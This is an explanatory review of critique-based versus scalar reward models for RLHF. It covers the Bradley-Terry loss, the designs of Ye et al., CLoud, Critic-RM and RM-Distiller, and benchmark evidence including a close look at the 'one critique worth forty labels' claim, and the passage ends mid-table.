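# Critique-based and scalar reward models: what written critiques add, and how strong the evidence is

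## How the two kinds of reward model work, and what is claimed for critiques

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers so that training can push the language model towards higher-scoring ones. The usual reward model returns only a number. Since about 2024, several research groups have built reward models that write or receive a short assessment of the answer in ordinary language, called a critique, before giving a score or a verdict. Supporters say that critiques make the feedback richer, reduce bias, reduce the need for human labelling and help the reward model handle unfamiliar material.

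Both kinds of reward model are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure used to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and say which they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict those choices. The language model, now called the policy, then answers new prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most developers also penalise the policy for drifting far from its starting point, since a reward model's scores are least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers have to learn this environment from human preferences.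 If the reward model captures those preferences badly, training pushes the policy towards answers people don't want.

### Preference pairs and the scalar reward model

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one of which a labeller has marked as better. Suppose the prompt asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth, and why. Answer A is "About eight minutes, because the Sun is 150 million kilometres away and light travels 300,000 kilometres a second." Answer B is the same except that it gives the speed as 30,000 kilometres a second. The labeller prefers A. B has the right time, but its reason doesn't support it, because at that speed the trip would take about 83 minutes.

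Developers build a scalar reward model from a language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) with a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number, the score. Computing the score takes one pass through the network.

The standard training loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of the two strengths added together. Take exp(score) as the strength, and let a and b be the scores of answers A and B. The probability that a labeller prefers A is then

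P = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

and the loss on a pair where the labeller did prefer A is −log P, with the natural logarithm. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the gap is 0.8, P is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. With the scores the other way round, P would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Widening the correct gap to 2.0 brings the loss down to 0.13, so training goes on pushing the two scores apart, with less and less force.

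Only the gap between the two scores matters. As Lambert points out, adding ten points to both changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 only has meaning relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt. The plain loss also ignores how much better A is, so some developers subtract a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. Meta did this for Llama 2 but dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) call it unclear why a model for paired comparisons, which they trace to matching game players, should turn sparse comparisons of answers into usable rewards, though they grant that it is common and successful.

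In early 2024, Lambert listed three strengths of scalar reward models in Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*. They need no prompt telling them how to judge, they produce one output for any text, and their rewards are finely graded. He thought the fine grading was a large advantage for reinforcement learning, and he worried about judges that only pick a winner. He still expected generative reward models, which give their verdict as text, to become just as good or better in the long run.

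### Four ways to use text in a reward model

Take answer B, the one with the wrong speed of light, as the answer to score.

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, keep the scalar model but add a written critique to its input. A separate language model gets the prompt and answer B and writes something like "the time is right, but the stated speed is ten times too low". This critique goes after the answer, and the scalar model scores the whole string. Training still uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but on answers with their critiques. The separate model must also write a critique for every new answer, because the scalar model has learned to score answers that come with one.

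*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that uses the outside critic only during training. The model keeps the language model's text layer and adds a scoring layer next to it. It writes its own critique of answer B, and the scoring layer then produces a number from the prompt, answer and critique. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Critic-RM, which follows the same order of steps.

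A model can also drop the scoring layer and write out its judgment. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt for this from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. Given the prompt, a language model compares two answers, explains its judgment briefly, and then outputs A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. On the sunlight pair, a good judge would write a sentence or two about the speed of light and finish with "A".

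A verdict-only model skips the explanation and outputs "A" directly. *JudgeBench* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) includes one, called Vanilla. Such a model can still give a graded reward: *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes work that uses the probability of the verdict token as the score. A model that assigns "A" a probability of 0.69 gives the same signal as the scalar model in the worked example.

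| Design | What the model gets | What it outputs | Generative? | Critique-based? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar model | Prompt, answer | A number | No | No |
| Outside critique, scalar score | Prompt, answer, another model's critique | A number | No | Yes |
| Self-written critique, scalar score | Prompt, answer | A critique, then a number | Partly | Yes |
| Critique, then verdict in text | Prompt, one or two answers | A critique, then a verdict | Yes | Yes |
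| Verdict-only | Prompt, one or two answers | A verdict | Yes | No |

The verdict-only model in the bottom row of the table is the hardest to classify. It is generative because its output is text, but not critique-based because no assessment comes before the verdict. The literature does not distinguish the two properties. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) defines generative reward models as models that generate critiques, which leaves verdict-only models without a category. Yet it gives "The score of this response is 3 out of 5" as an example of a critique, although that sentence contains no assessment. Zhong and colleagues define generative reward models more broadly, with written reasoning optional.

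If a model that writes an explanation and then a verdict beats a scalar model, the gain could come from the explanation or from keeping the pretrained text layer instead of training a new scoring layer from scratch. Adding a verdict-only model with the same base and the same preference pairs to the comparison would separate these two effects. So would training a scalar model once with critiques and once without.

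In comparisons, the two kinds of model often also differ in whether they judge answers separately or together. In Wu's terms, pointwise scoring gives each answer a score by itself, while pairwise scoring shows the model both answers and asks for the better one. Scalar models are nearly always pointwise, and the MT-Bench prompt is pairwise. The two sunlight answers differ in a single number, so the task is much easier when the model sees them side by side. But a pairwise judge can favour whichever answer comes first, and comparing every pair among sixteen answers takes 120 judgments, against sixteen pointwise scores. When a pairwise judge beats a pointwise scalar model, some of its lead may come from seeing both answers at once.

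### Why a critique might help, and what it cannot do

Ankner and colleagues argue that writing a critique gives a reward model more computation with which to judge an answer. A scalar model has to do all its reasoning in a single pass through the network. To catch the error in answer B from the numbers alone, it would have to divide 150 million by 30,000, convert the result to minutes and compare it with eight in that one pass. A model that writes a critique runs one pass per token, and each pass can build on the text already written. It can also write several critiques of the same answer and average the scores, so the developer can use more computation to get a better estimate.

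Yu and colleagues argue that outputting only a scalar leaves unused much of what a language model learned in pretraining, such as what the speed of light is and how people point out mistakes. They connect this to two weaknesses of scalar models, poor data efficiency and a tendency to reward the wrong features. This seems a good argument for text output in general, but it is a weaker one for critiques, since a verdict-only model also keeps the pretrained text layer.

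A reward model can also benefit from the critic's knowledge. If GPT-4 Turbo writes critiques for a reward model with seven billion parameters, they can include facts the smaller model never learned. Yu and colleagues object that strong critics are expensive to run at scale, and that the method doesn't help a developer whose own model is already the strongest available. Having a strong model label preference pairs without explanations also passes on its knowledge, and costs less.

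There is a limit on all of this. Suppose the critic gets only the prompt and the answers, as in the designs above. Then, for anyone who already has the prompt and the answers, the critiques carry no further information about which answer the labeller chose:

P(label | prompt, answers, critiques) = P(label | prompt, answers)

The critic may write a different text each time, but this randomness has nothing to do with the labeller. In the formal set-up of Ankner and colleagues, each critique is sampled from a distribution that depends only on the prompt and answer. Yu and colleagues treat the critique as a hidden step between the answer and the preference, with the same two inputs. An ideal judge, with unlimited computation and knowledge, would therefore gain nothing from reading critiques. Real reward models are far from ideal and can gain from the extra computation, from knowledge the critic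 already had, or from easier learning. Learning is easier because the scoring layer only has to learn that labellers dislike answers whose critiques contain phrases like "ten times too low", and no longer has to detect wrong physics in the network's internal state.

Critiques cannot remove noise from the labels. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench* that accuracy on several older preference test sets has a ceiling between 60 and 70% because labellers disagree. If two people would label the same pair differently, a critique based only on that pair cannot show which of them labelled it.

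The argument fails where the critic has information beyond the prompt and the answers. A critic that has run the code in an answer or looked up a source adds new facts, as does a labeller who writes down why A was better. Critic-RM is a mixed case. Yu and colleagues keep only the training critiques whose scores agree with the human label, so those critiques carry information about the label. In use, the model has no label to filter by, so it may have learned to rely on critiques more than its own unfiltered ones justify. Only an experiment can measure how much harm that does.

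Each possible source of gain also produces a different pattern of results. A gain from computation should appear even when a model writes critiques without outside help, and mostly on problems that take several steps, such as mathematics and code. A gain from borrowed knowledge should disappear once the critic is no better than the reward model it serves. A gain from easier learning should be largest when preference pairs are scarce and shrink as they accumulate.

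### The four claims

Henry (2024) makes all four claims for critiques in one passage of *LLM Judges as Reward Models*, a post on the website of Atla, a company that sells judge models. Henry writes that critique-based reward models provide richer feedback than a simple score, that their analysis "helps address biases and improves the generalization of LLMs", and that they can reduce the need for human annotation. The post contains no experiments of its own and rests mainly on summaries of Ye and colleagues and of Ankner and colleagues. Henry also raises the open question of whether specialised judges would write better critiques than general-purpose models, and Atla has an interest in the answer.

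The research papers claim less, and their claims differ. Ye and colleagues come closest to claiming the full list. They say in their abstract that critiques offer "richer signals and more robust features", improve accuracy and data efficiency, and reduce the reliance on costly human annotation. They also claim gains in interpretability and robustness, and present critiques as a remedy for reward models that overfit to superficial features and then do badly on unfamiliar data. Ankner and colleagues claim better accuracy on preference pairs and better results in best-of-N selection, where the developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They do not mention bias or saving labels in their abstract. Yu and colleagues claim gains in accuracy and data efficiency.

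Mahan and colleagues make the clearest claim about generalisation in *Generative Reward Models* (2024). Their trained judge matches Bradley-Terry reward models on prompts like those in its training data and does significantly better on other kinds of prompts. But they train one version that reasons before its verdict and another that gives the verdict directly, so the main result concerns generative models and does not by itself show how much the written reasoning contributes.

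Richer feedback is the vaguest of the four claims. A critique obviously contains more information than a score, but this matters only if some of that information reaches the policy. In designs with a scoring layer, the training step discards the text and gives the policy one score per answer. At best, that score is more accurate. To test the claim, researchers would need to train the same policy with each kind of reward model and evaluate the results using human judges or a test that neither reward model influenced. Alternatively, they could let the policy read the critiques and compare it with a policy that gets only the scores. Wu calls critiques more expressive than scalar rewards and better suited to fine-grained guidance, but adds that some learning algorithms cannot use them without further processing.

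Testing the claim that critiques reduce bias requires pairs in which the worse answer has a superficial advantage, such as being longer, having more formatting, or coming first. If the claim is true, a critique-based model should lose less accuracy on these pairs than a scalar model trained on the same labels. Higher overall accuracy would not show that bias has fallen, since a model can improve at mathematics and still favor long answers just as much. It also makes sense to check the critic for the same bias, because a critic that favors long answers will praise length in its critiques.

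Plotting accuracy against the number of labelled pairs, with and without critiques, shows how many human labels the critiques save. The saving is the horizontal distance between the curves, which is how many more labels the plain model needs to reach the same accuracy. A fair account would include the price of the critiques and any labels used to choose them. A tougher comparison spends the same budget on having the strong model that writes the critiques label extra pairs instead. If that works equally well, the saving is due to the strong model rather than the critiques.

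Generalisation means accuracy on prompts, tasks or answer sources that the training data did not cover. It is best measured by how much accuracy drops from familiar to unfamiliar pairs, because a model that is more accurate on both by the same amount has not generalised better. Test sets tend to make this drop hard to measure, because many popular benchmarks reuse prompts that have been public for years and may have been in a strong critic's training data.

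### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a few public test sets.

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. The prompts fall into four categories, which are chat, hard chat, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing gets about 50% right.

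*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

*RM-Bench* (2024), by Liu and colleagues, tests reward models' sensitivity to small errors and to style. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), it has about 1,330 prompts, each with three good and three bad answers. Each set of three has a concise answer, a detailed one, and a detailed one with formatting. Pairing every good answer with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt, and in the hard ones the bad answer is more elaborate than the good one.

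*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes JudgeBench as 350 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, labeled by objective correctness rather than human preference. Judges that compare two answers evaluate each pair twice, once in each order, to limit the effect of position.

Generative reward models tend to trail the existing ones on tests like these, according to Lambert. Malik and colleagues report more mixed results. A scalar model with eight billion parameters has the highest average, 84.1%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge, leads in mathematics with 89.8%, against the scalar model's 77.6%. This gap is consistent with the computation argument but is weak evidence for it, because the two models also differ in size, training data and much else.

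All four benchmarks measure static accuracy, the share of a fixed set of comparisons that the reward model gets right. This is easy to measure, but it doesn't directly show whether the reward model will produce a better policy, which is what developers want. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), by Frick and colleagues, found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues find that RewardBench 2 scores correlate well with best-of-N results but predict reinforcement learning results less reliably. A reward model built on a different model family from the policy can do significantly worse in training than its benchmark score suggests.

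## Critiques supplied by an outside model: the claim that one critique is worth forty labels

In 2024, Ye and colleagues at Cohere, a company that develops language models, estimated that a high-quality critique written by a language model is worth about 40 ordinary human-labeled preference pairs. The estimate rests on one comparison, in which training on 5,000 pairs with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, their best critic, gave better results than training on 200,000 pairs without critiques. Under other conditions in the same set of experiments, adding critiques made no difference or made the results worse.

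### The experiment

The starting dataset was 5,000 human-labelled preference pairs from open-ended conversations between users and a chatbot. The labellers also rated how much better the preferred answer was. They chose a rating above "slightly better" for only 13.4% of pairs, so most of the labels record a weak preference. The training loss was the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin that increased with this rating.

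Six language models served as critics: Meta's LLaMA2-7B-Chat and LLaMA2-70B-Chat, Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, Cohere's Command R (35 billion parameters) and Command R+ (103 billion), and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Each critic got a prompt and one answer and wrote a short paragraph on how helpful and correct the answer was. It saw neither the other answer nor the human label. Each critic wrote one critique for each of the two answers in a pair, so 5,000 pairs required 10,000 critiques per critic.

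Ye and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on the answers together with their critiques, using the same critic in training and at test. The baseline was a scalar model trained on the same 5,000 pairs but given no critiques.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for uses for a paperclip, and the labeller preferred an answer that lists a handful, such as marking pages and making a zipper pull. Command R+ praised the list as concise and varied. GPT-4 Turbo criticized it for lacking depth and creativity, and named uses the list had left out, such as pressing a recessed reset button or ejecting a SIM card. A good critic can therefore find fault with the better answer of a pair, and the reward model has to learn from the labels how much such complaints matter.

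The researchers built reward models from three checkpoints, or saved language models. Two of them, LLaMA2-7B-Base and Command-35B-Base, are base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The third is Command R, which Cohere made by fine-tuning Command-35B-Base, partly on preference data. Comparing Command R with Command-35B-Base shows what critiques add when a model has already had extensive training in judging answers. The researchers trained each reward model for only one pass over the 5,000 pairs, because longer training led to overfitting.

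### Results by starting checkpoint

The main test was RewardBench. Lambert and colleagues average scores over categories instead of pooling all prompts, so a small category can count as much as a large one. The figures below are also averages over categories, with equal weights for the four that Ye and colleagues used.

| Critic | LLaMA2-7B-Base | Command-35B-Base | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain model) | 49.7% | 56.5% | 69.5% |
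| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 47.0% | 57.3% | 61.2% |
| Command R | 51.6% | 59.2% | 65.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 53.9% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 52.9% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| Command R+ | 54.7% | 61.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0% | 68.0% | 70.4% |

For the two base models, nearly every critic helps, and GPT-4 Turbo helps most. Its critiques add 8.3 points for LLaMA2-7B-Base and 11.5 for Command-35B-Base. Ye and colleagues report larger gains of 16 and 14 points. Weighting the categories by their number of prompts gives about 12 points for both models, so neither calculation reproduces the published gains, though both show an improvement. Much of the improvement is in reasoning, where accuracy rises from 54.5% to 75.0% for the smaller model and from 71.8% to 85.3% for the larger one.

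For Command R, critiques from five of the six critics lower average accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raise it by 0.9 points, about the size of the sampling error on this many prompts. The gain comes entirely from Chat Hard, the category where the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Accuracy there rises from 73.9 to 82.5%, while it falls slightly in the other three categories. If every prompt counted equally, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques would lower overall accuracy from 77.8 to 77.2%.

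The results are clearer on the second test set, PandaLM, which has 762 prompts with answers from different language models. Three people labelled each pair independently. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raise accuracy from 25.1% to 42.1% for the LLaMA model and from 36.8% to 50.7% for Command-35B-Base. For Command R they lower it from 63.4% to 51.3%, which is worse than with any other critic and hardly better than guessing. With 762 prompts, a twelve-point drop is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of test prompts. PandaLM's labels are ordinary human preferences, which reward models are supposed to predict, so this result should count for more than the small gain on RewardBench.

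Weak critics can do harm even when there is much room for improvement. LLaMA2-7B-Chat's critiques lowered the smaller base model's accuracy from 60.0 to 38.8% on safety and from 54.5 to 43.1% on reasoning. They also raised its accuracy on ordinary chat from 20.1 to 56.7%, so the overall loss was only 2.7 points. The researchers also compared critiques from five of the critics with GPT-4's, scoring them for factual accuracy and coverage. LLaMA2-7B-Chat came last on both, and Command R+ was the most accurate. This fits the main results, but it is modest evidence that a critique's accuracy matters, because the comparison covers only five critics and uses GPT-4 as the standard.

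One cell of the table tests whether critiques help through extra computation or through knowledge from another model. When Command R writes critiques for a reward model that was itself initialized from Command R, the critiques add computation but no knowledge from a different model. If extra computation produced the gains, they should appear here too. Instead, the average score falls by 3.7 points, and the reasoning score falls from 90.3% to 87.9%. This suggests that the gains elsewhere come largely from the critic's knowledge.

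But borrowed knowledge can't fully explain the results either, because Command R+ is about three times as large as Command R and its critiques do even more harm, lowering reasoning accuracy from 90.3% to 72.8%. Ye and colleagues suspect that Command R had already been trained on so much preference data that critiques could add little. That would explain the lack of a gain, but not a loss. More likely, Command R had learned to judge answers without critiques, and 5,000 pairs were too few for it to adjust to answers with them. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The results also give only one accuracy for each combination, with no repeated runs, so some of the odder numbers could be due to chance variation in training.

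Command R scores 69.5% without critiques, higher than Command-35B-Base scores with the best critic. Starting from Command R raises the score more than adding GPT-4 Turbo's critiques does, and it needs no critic afterwards. However, Command R was trained on preference data that cost money to collect.

### Where the figure of forty comes from

The researchers trained plain models on 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs and plotted their RewardBench scores as a curve. They then looked for the point on that curve that matched the score of models trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques. If a plain model needs n pairs to reach that score, the exchange rate is n / 5,000.

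| Critic for the 5,000 pairs | Plain pairs with the same score | Plain pairs per pair with critiques | Labels saved per training critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R or LLaMA2-70B-Chat | about 62,000 | 12 | 6 |
| Command R+ | about 90,000 | 18 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 | more than 40 | more than 19 |

The last column is lower because each pair has two critiques. With GPT-4 Turbo, 10,000 critiques replace at least 195,000 labels, or about 19.5 labels each. The paper's introduction equates one critique with 40 pairs, but the correct comparison, given in its conclusion, is between one pair with critiques and 40 pairs.

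Ye and colleagues describe the checkpoint behind the curves as the "35B Command R base model", which could mean either of the two 35-billion-parameter models. The results suggest it was Command-35B-Base. Critiques from Command R and LLaMA2-70B-Chat have the same exchange rate, and they lead to the same score, 59.2%, only with that checkpoint. If the researchers had started from Command R, these critiques would have produced no gain to convert into labels. At 5,000 pairs, the Command R model trained without critiques already beats the versions trained with critiques from Command R, LLaMA2-70B-Chat and Command R+. The exchange rates therefore apply to a base model with no earlier preference training.

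All three rates are indirect estimates. No plain model was trained on 62,000 or 90,000 pairs. Both numbers are interpolated between the results for 50,000 and 100,000 pairs, and if those two results are close, a small change in either would move both numbers a lot. The rate for GPT-4 Turbo is a lower bound and could be 45 or 400, because the plain curve ends at 200,000 pairs without reaching its score.

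The rate also depends on how many labelled pairs the developer already has. The researchers added Command R+ critiques to the larger datasets too, and plotted the results as a second curve. It lies well above the curve without critiques at 5,000 and 50,000 pairs, is still ahead at 100,000, and meets it near 200,000, where adding 400,000 critiques leaves the average score about the same. The exchange rate falls from 18 to one at the left end of the graph to one to one at the right end.

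We would expect this pattern if critiques mainly make learning easier. Chat Hard is an exception to the average. There, the plain model gets worse as it trains on more pairs, and the model with critiques loses less, so a gap remains even at 200,000 pairs. The paper describes the reasoning results inconsistently. In the main text, the two curves converge at 20,000 pairs, which is not one of the four training set sizes, while the appendix describes a consistent lead for critiques. The paper has no second curve for GPT-4 Turbo, so it is unknown whether a stronger critic would still help a model with 200,000 labels.

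### A weak baseline

With 5,000 training pairs and no critiques, the reward models did worse than chance on ordinary chat, the easiest category for most reward models. The one built on Command-35B-Base picked the right answer 24.9% of the time, and the one built on LLaMA2-7B-Base 20.1%. Scores this far below 50% on 358 prompts mean that the models had learned to prefer the wrong answers. Adding critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised the Command model's score only to 38.3%, still below chance.

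Ye and colleagues report that more labels fix the low chat accuracy, which reaches 91% once the reward model has seen 10,000 pairs. A rise from 24.9% to 91% in one of four equally weighted categories adds 16.5 points to the average, more than the 11.5 points that GPT-4 Turbo's critiques added at 5,000 pairs. If the plain model also reaches 91% and holds its level in the other categories, 5,000 extra labels raise the equally weighted average more than the best critiques do, and each critique is worth at most two labels. The plain model probably doesn't hold its level, given its decline on Chat Hard, and weighting by number of prompts would make chat count for much less. Still, if the rate can fall from forty to two when the weighting changes, it isn't a stable property of critiques.

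All of these models also scored far below the best of their time. Cohere's May 2024 entry on the RewardBench leaderboard averages 89.5% over the four categories, while the best model in this experiment averages 70.4%. The experiment has no data on what a critique is worth at scores around 90%, which is what developers need to know if they want a competitive reward model.

The researchers did not train a policy with any of their reward models, which they list as a limitation. They assume that a reward model with higher test accuracy will produce a better policy. The RewardBench and RLHF results in the previous section suggest that this assumption often fails, so the claim that one critique is worth forty labels applies only to accuracy on a static test set.

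### Is it the critique, or the critic's knowledge?

A human label is paid for once, but this design needs a critic for as long as the reward model is in use. Suppose a developer trains a policy on 100,000 prompts and samples eight answers to each. The reward model then has to score 800,000 answers, and GPT-4 Turbo has to write a critique of each one, eighty times as many critiques as it wrote to train the reward model. Continuous access to a stronger model is therefore part of what replaces the missing labels. This leads to the distillation objection that the gain may come from passing on the stronger model's knowledge, which could also be done without critiques.

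Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to score each answer from 0 to 10 without writing anything else, and counted a pair as correct if the preferred answer got the higher score. Command R+ got 54.6% of pairs right on chat, 27.7% on Chat Hard, 67.1% on safety and 6.7% on reasoning. A model trained to imitate such poor scores could hardly do better, so the value of Command R+'s critiques would have to come from the written text rather than from its ability to score answers.

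The 6.7% accuracy on reasoning is suspiciously low, because random scores with no ties would give 50%. The researchers explain that many of the errors were ties, in which Command R+ gave the correct and the faulty answer the same score, and that ties counted as wrong. Scalar models rarely tie, since their scores have many decimal places. If all the failures on reasoning were ties and each counted as half right, the judge's accuracy would be 53%, so its true ability lies between 6.7% and 53%. When the researchers had Command R+ write a critique before its score, accuracy on reasoning rose to 36.9%, which they attribute to a wider spread of scores. A wider spread helps a judge restricted to eleven possible scores, but a scalar model has no such restriction.

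The RewardBench leaderboard gives a better estimate of how well Command R+ judges answers. When it compared two answers shown together, it scored 70.4% on reasoning and 95.1% on chat. Seeing both answers makes the task easier, as Ye and colleagues note, but a developer who wanted labels for preference pairs would ask for them this way. The reward model that started from Command-35B-Base and was given Command R+ critiques still beats Command R+ itself in three categories, with 81.4% against 70.4% on reasoning, 71.5% against 57.6% on Chat Hard and 61.8% against 55.6% on safety, which favours the method. But the plain reward model from the same checkpoint also beats Command R+ in all three, with 71.8%, 69.3% and 60.0%, so the human labels account for a good part of the lead. There is no such comparison for GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the critiques behind the claim that one critique is worth forty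 labels.

The missing control is a scalar model trained on extra labels from the same critic, GPT-4 Turbo, for the same money. GPT-4 Turbo would compare the two answers in each of tens of thousands of new pairs, and the scalar model would learn from these labels along with the 5,000 human ones. It would then score answers without GPT-4 Turbo.

### A closer comparison from 2026

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) come close to running this control, with newer models, in *RM-Distiller*. They built scalar reward models on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, using 10,000 prompts and no human labels. A teacher model, either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B, chose the better answer in each pair. They trained one reward model on the teacher's labels alone. They trained another on the same pairs, with the same teacher, but used the method of Ye and colleagues, which also gives the reward model the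 teacher's critiques in training and at test.

| Reward model | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels only | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Teacher's labels and critiques | 75.4% | 78.0% |
| Teacher's scores and edited answers, no critique at test | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| The same, with training to keep up language skills | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Teacher used directly as judge | 82.4% | 83.9% |

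In the first two rows, critiques add five or six points on RewardBench over labels from the same model, which counts against the simplest form of the distillation objection. The baseline is also stronger than the one from 2024. With GPT-4o as the teacher, it scores 93.3% on chat, although only 37.7% on Chat Hard. The comparison is not quite the missing control, because it fixes the number of pairs rather than the amount spent on the teacher, and only one of the two reward models gets the teacher's help at test time.

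The next two rows show that the teacher can pass on as much knowledge without critiques at test time. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the teacher scores both answers, and the reward model learns to reproduce the difference between the scores. The teacher also identifies what is wrong with the worse answer and rewrites it with as few changes as possible, so that the two versions differ only in what was wrong. With these two steps, the reward model slightly outperforms the one that reads critiques. A third step, in which it also learns to imitate the teacher's writing, extends the lead to 4.1 points with GPT-4o and 2.2 with Qwen3-14B. The teacher produces something like a critique while it edits, but the reward model never sees it, and the teacher isn't needed after training. Zhou and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and had an interest in their own doing better, so the small differences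 are weak evidence.

They also repeated the comparison using the dataset's original preference labels instead of the teacher's. On RewardBench, the plain model scored 73.8%, and critiques raised this to 82.2% with GPT-4o as critic and 79.7% with Qwen3-14B. On RM-Bench, which tests for small errors and for the influence of style, the plain model averaged 63.1%, and critiques lowered this to 62.4% and 61.2%, respectively. A developer who checked only one benchmark could therefore decide for or against critiques depending on which one they chose.

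A high exchange rate also does not require critiques at test time. When Zhou and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 prompts, their full method scored 76.1% with GPT-4o as the teacher, while the plain model scored only 70.3% with ten times as many prompts. The reward model received no input from GPT-4o when judging. By the arithmetic that gave forty labels per critique, each prompt in the smaller set was worth more than ten in the larger one.

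## Reward models that write their own critiques: CLoud and Critic-RM

The method of Ye and colleagues requires an outside critic for every answer the reward model scores. Two other groups removed this requirement by training the reward model to write the critiques itself. Researchers at Databricks, MIT and the University of California, San Diego published CLoud, short for Critique-out-Loud, in August 2024. It is trained on a stronger model's critiques but runs without that model afterwards. Critic-RM, which a group at Meta published in November 2024 and presented at the NAACL conference in 2025, uses no stronger model at all. Both groups worked with Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 models, which newer models have since overtaken, so the comparisons within each paper matter more than the absolute scores.

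### How CLoud learns to write critiques

Ankner and colleagues started from the base models Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They took prompts from two public collections covering chat, instruction following and reasoning, and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct picked the better answer in each pair. It then critiqued each answer separately, with instructions to identify all the good and bad parts and not to give a numerical score.

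Training has three steps:

1. The language model learns to imitate the teacher's critiques through ordinary next-token training.
2. The fine-tuned model writes its own critique of every answer in the training set, and these critiques replace the teacher's.
3. The researchers add a scoring layer and train the whole model on the new set. The scoring layer reads the prompt, the answer and the self-generated critique.

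The third step uses a joint loss:

loss = −log P + λ × (critique loss)

P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the labelled answer wins, computed from the two scores. The critique loss adds up −log of the probability the model gives each token of the two critiques, so a token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the best values were 1.25 for the smaller model and 0.75 for the larger one. Ankner and colleagues included the critique term to keep the model from losing its ability to write critiques while it learned to score, and to keep it from overfitting to the scores.

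The critiques in the paper's examples are a few hundred words long, so CLoud needs hundreds of passes through the network to score an answer, while a scalar model needs one.

### CLoud's gains

The baseline was a scalar model built from the same checkpoint and trained on the same labelled pairs, but its learning rate was tuned separately. On RewardBench, CLoud beat the baseline by 4.65 points at 8B and 5.84 points at 70B, and led in all four categories. The 8B version of CLoud also beat the 70B scalar model on chat and safety. However, neither 70B model was among the best of its time. Yu and colleagues put CLoud's published average at about 82.8%, which would place the scalar baseline near 77%, while the strongest scalar model in their comparison, NVIDIA's Nemotron-RM, reached 92.0%.

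The gains in best-of-N selection were smaller. For each of the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a set of requests meant to reflect demanding real use, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote up to sixteen answers and the reward model chose one. A judge then compared that answer with one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With sixteen answers to choose from, CLoud raised the win rate by 1.84 points at 8B (about nine extra wins in 500) and 0.89 points at 70B (four or five extra wins). Ankner and colleagues averaged over four samples of answers because the win rate varied so much between samples.

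The researchers also tested whether more computation helps by sampling up to sixteen critiques of each answer and averaging the scores. Only the reasoning category improved, by at most 0.70 points at 8B and 0.49 at 70B, and the best-of-N results did not change. When they sorted the reasoning pairs by the number of sentences in the answers, only pairs with answers of one or two sentences gained consistently. On longer answers, accuracy fell once the model averaged more than eight critiques, although long problems should benefit most if critiques work by giving the model room to reason. This is evidence against sampling many critiques, not against writing one. A second critique mostly repeats the work of the first, and a model that cannot follow a long proof may make the same mistake in all sixteen critiques.

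Ankner and colleagues later presented CLoud at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on pluralistic alignment, which concerns models that serve people with different values. In the abstract, they add that a model can weigh several people's preferences in a critique, whereas a scalar model learns only their average. The experiments above can't support this, because every training pair has one label, from one model.

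### Self-generated or teacher-written critiques?

The second training step replaces the critiques of a 405B model with those of a much smaller one. To test whether this was necessary, Ankner and colleagues trained another version of CLoud on the 405B model's original critiques. This version still had to write its own critiques at test time.

The change cost 5.60 points on RewardBench at 8B and 3.03 at 70B. In best-of-16 selection it cost 3.31 and 1.56 points. Subtracting these losses from CLoud's gains shows how each version compares with the scalar model:

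| Difference from the scalar model, in points | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 70B | Best-of-16, 8B | Best-of-16, 70B |
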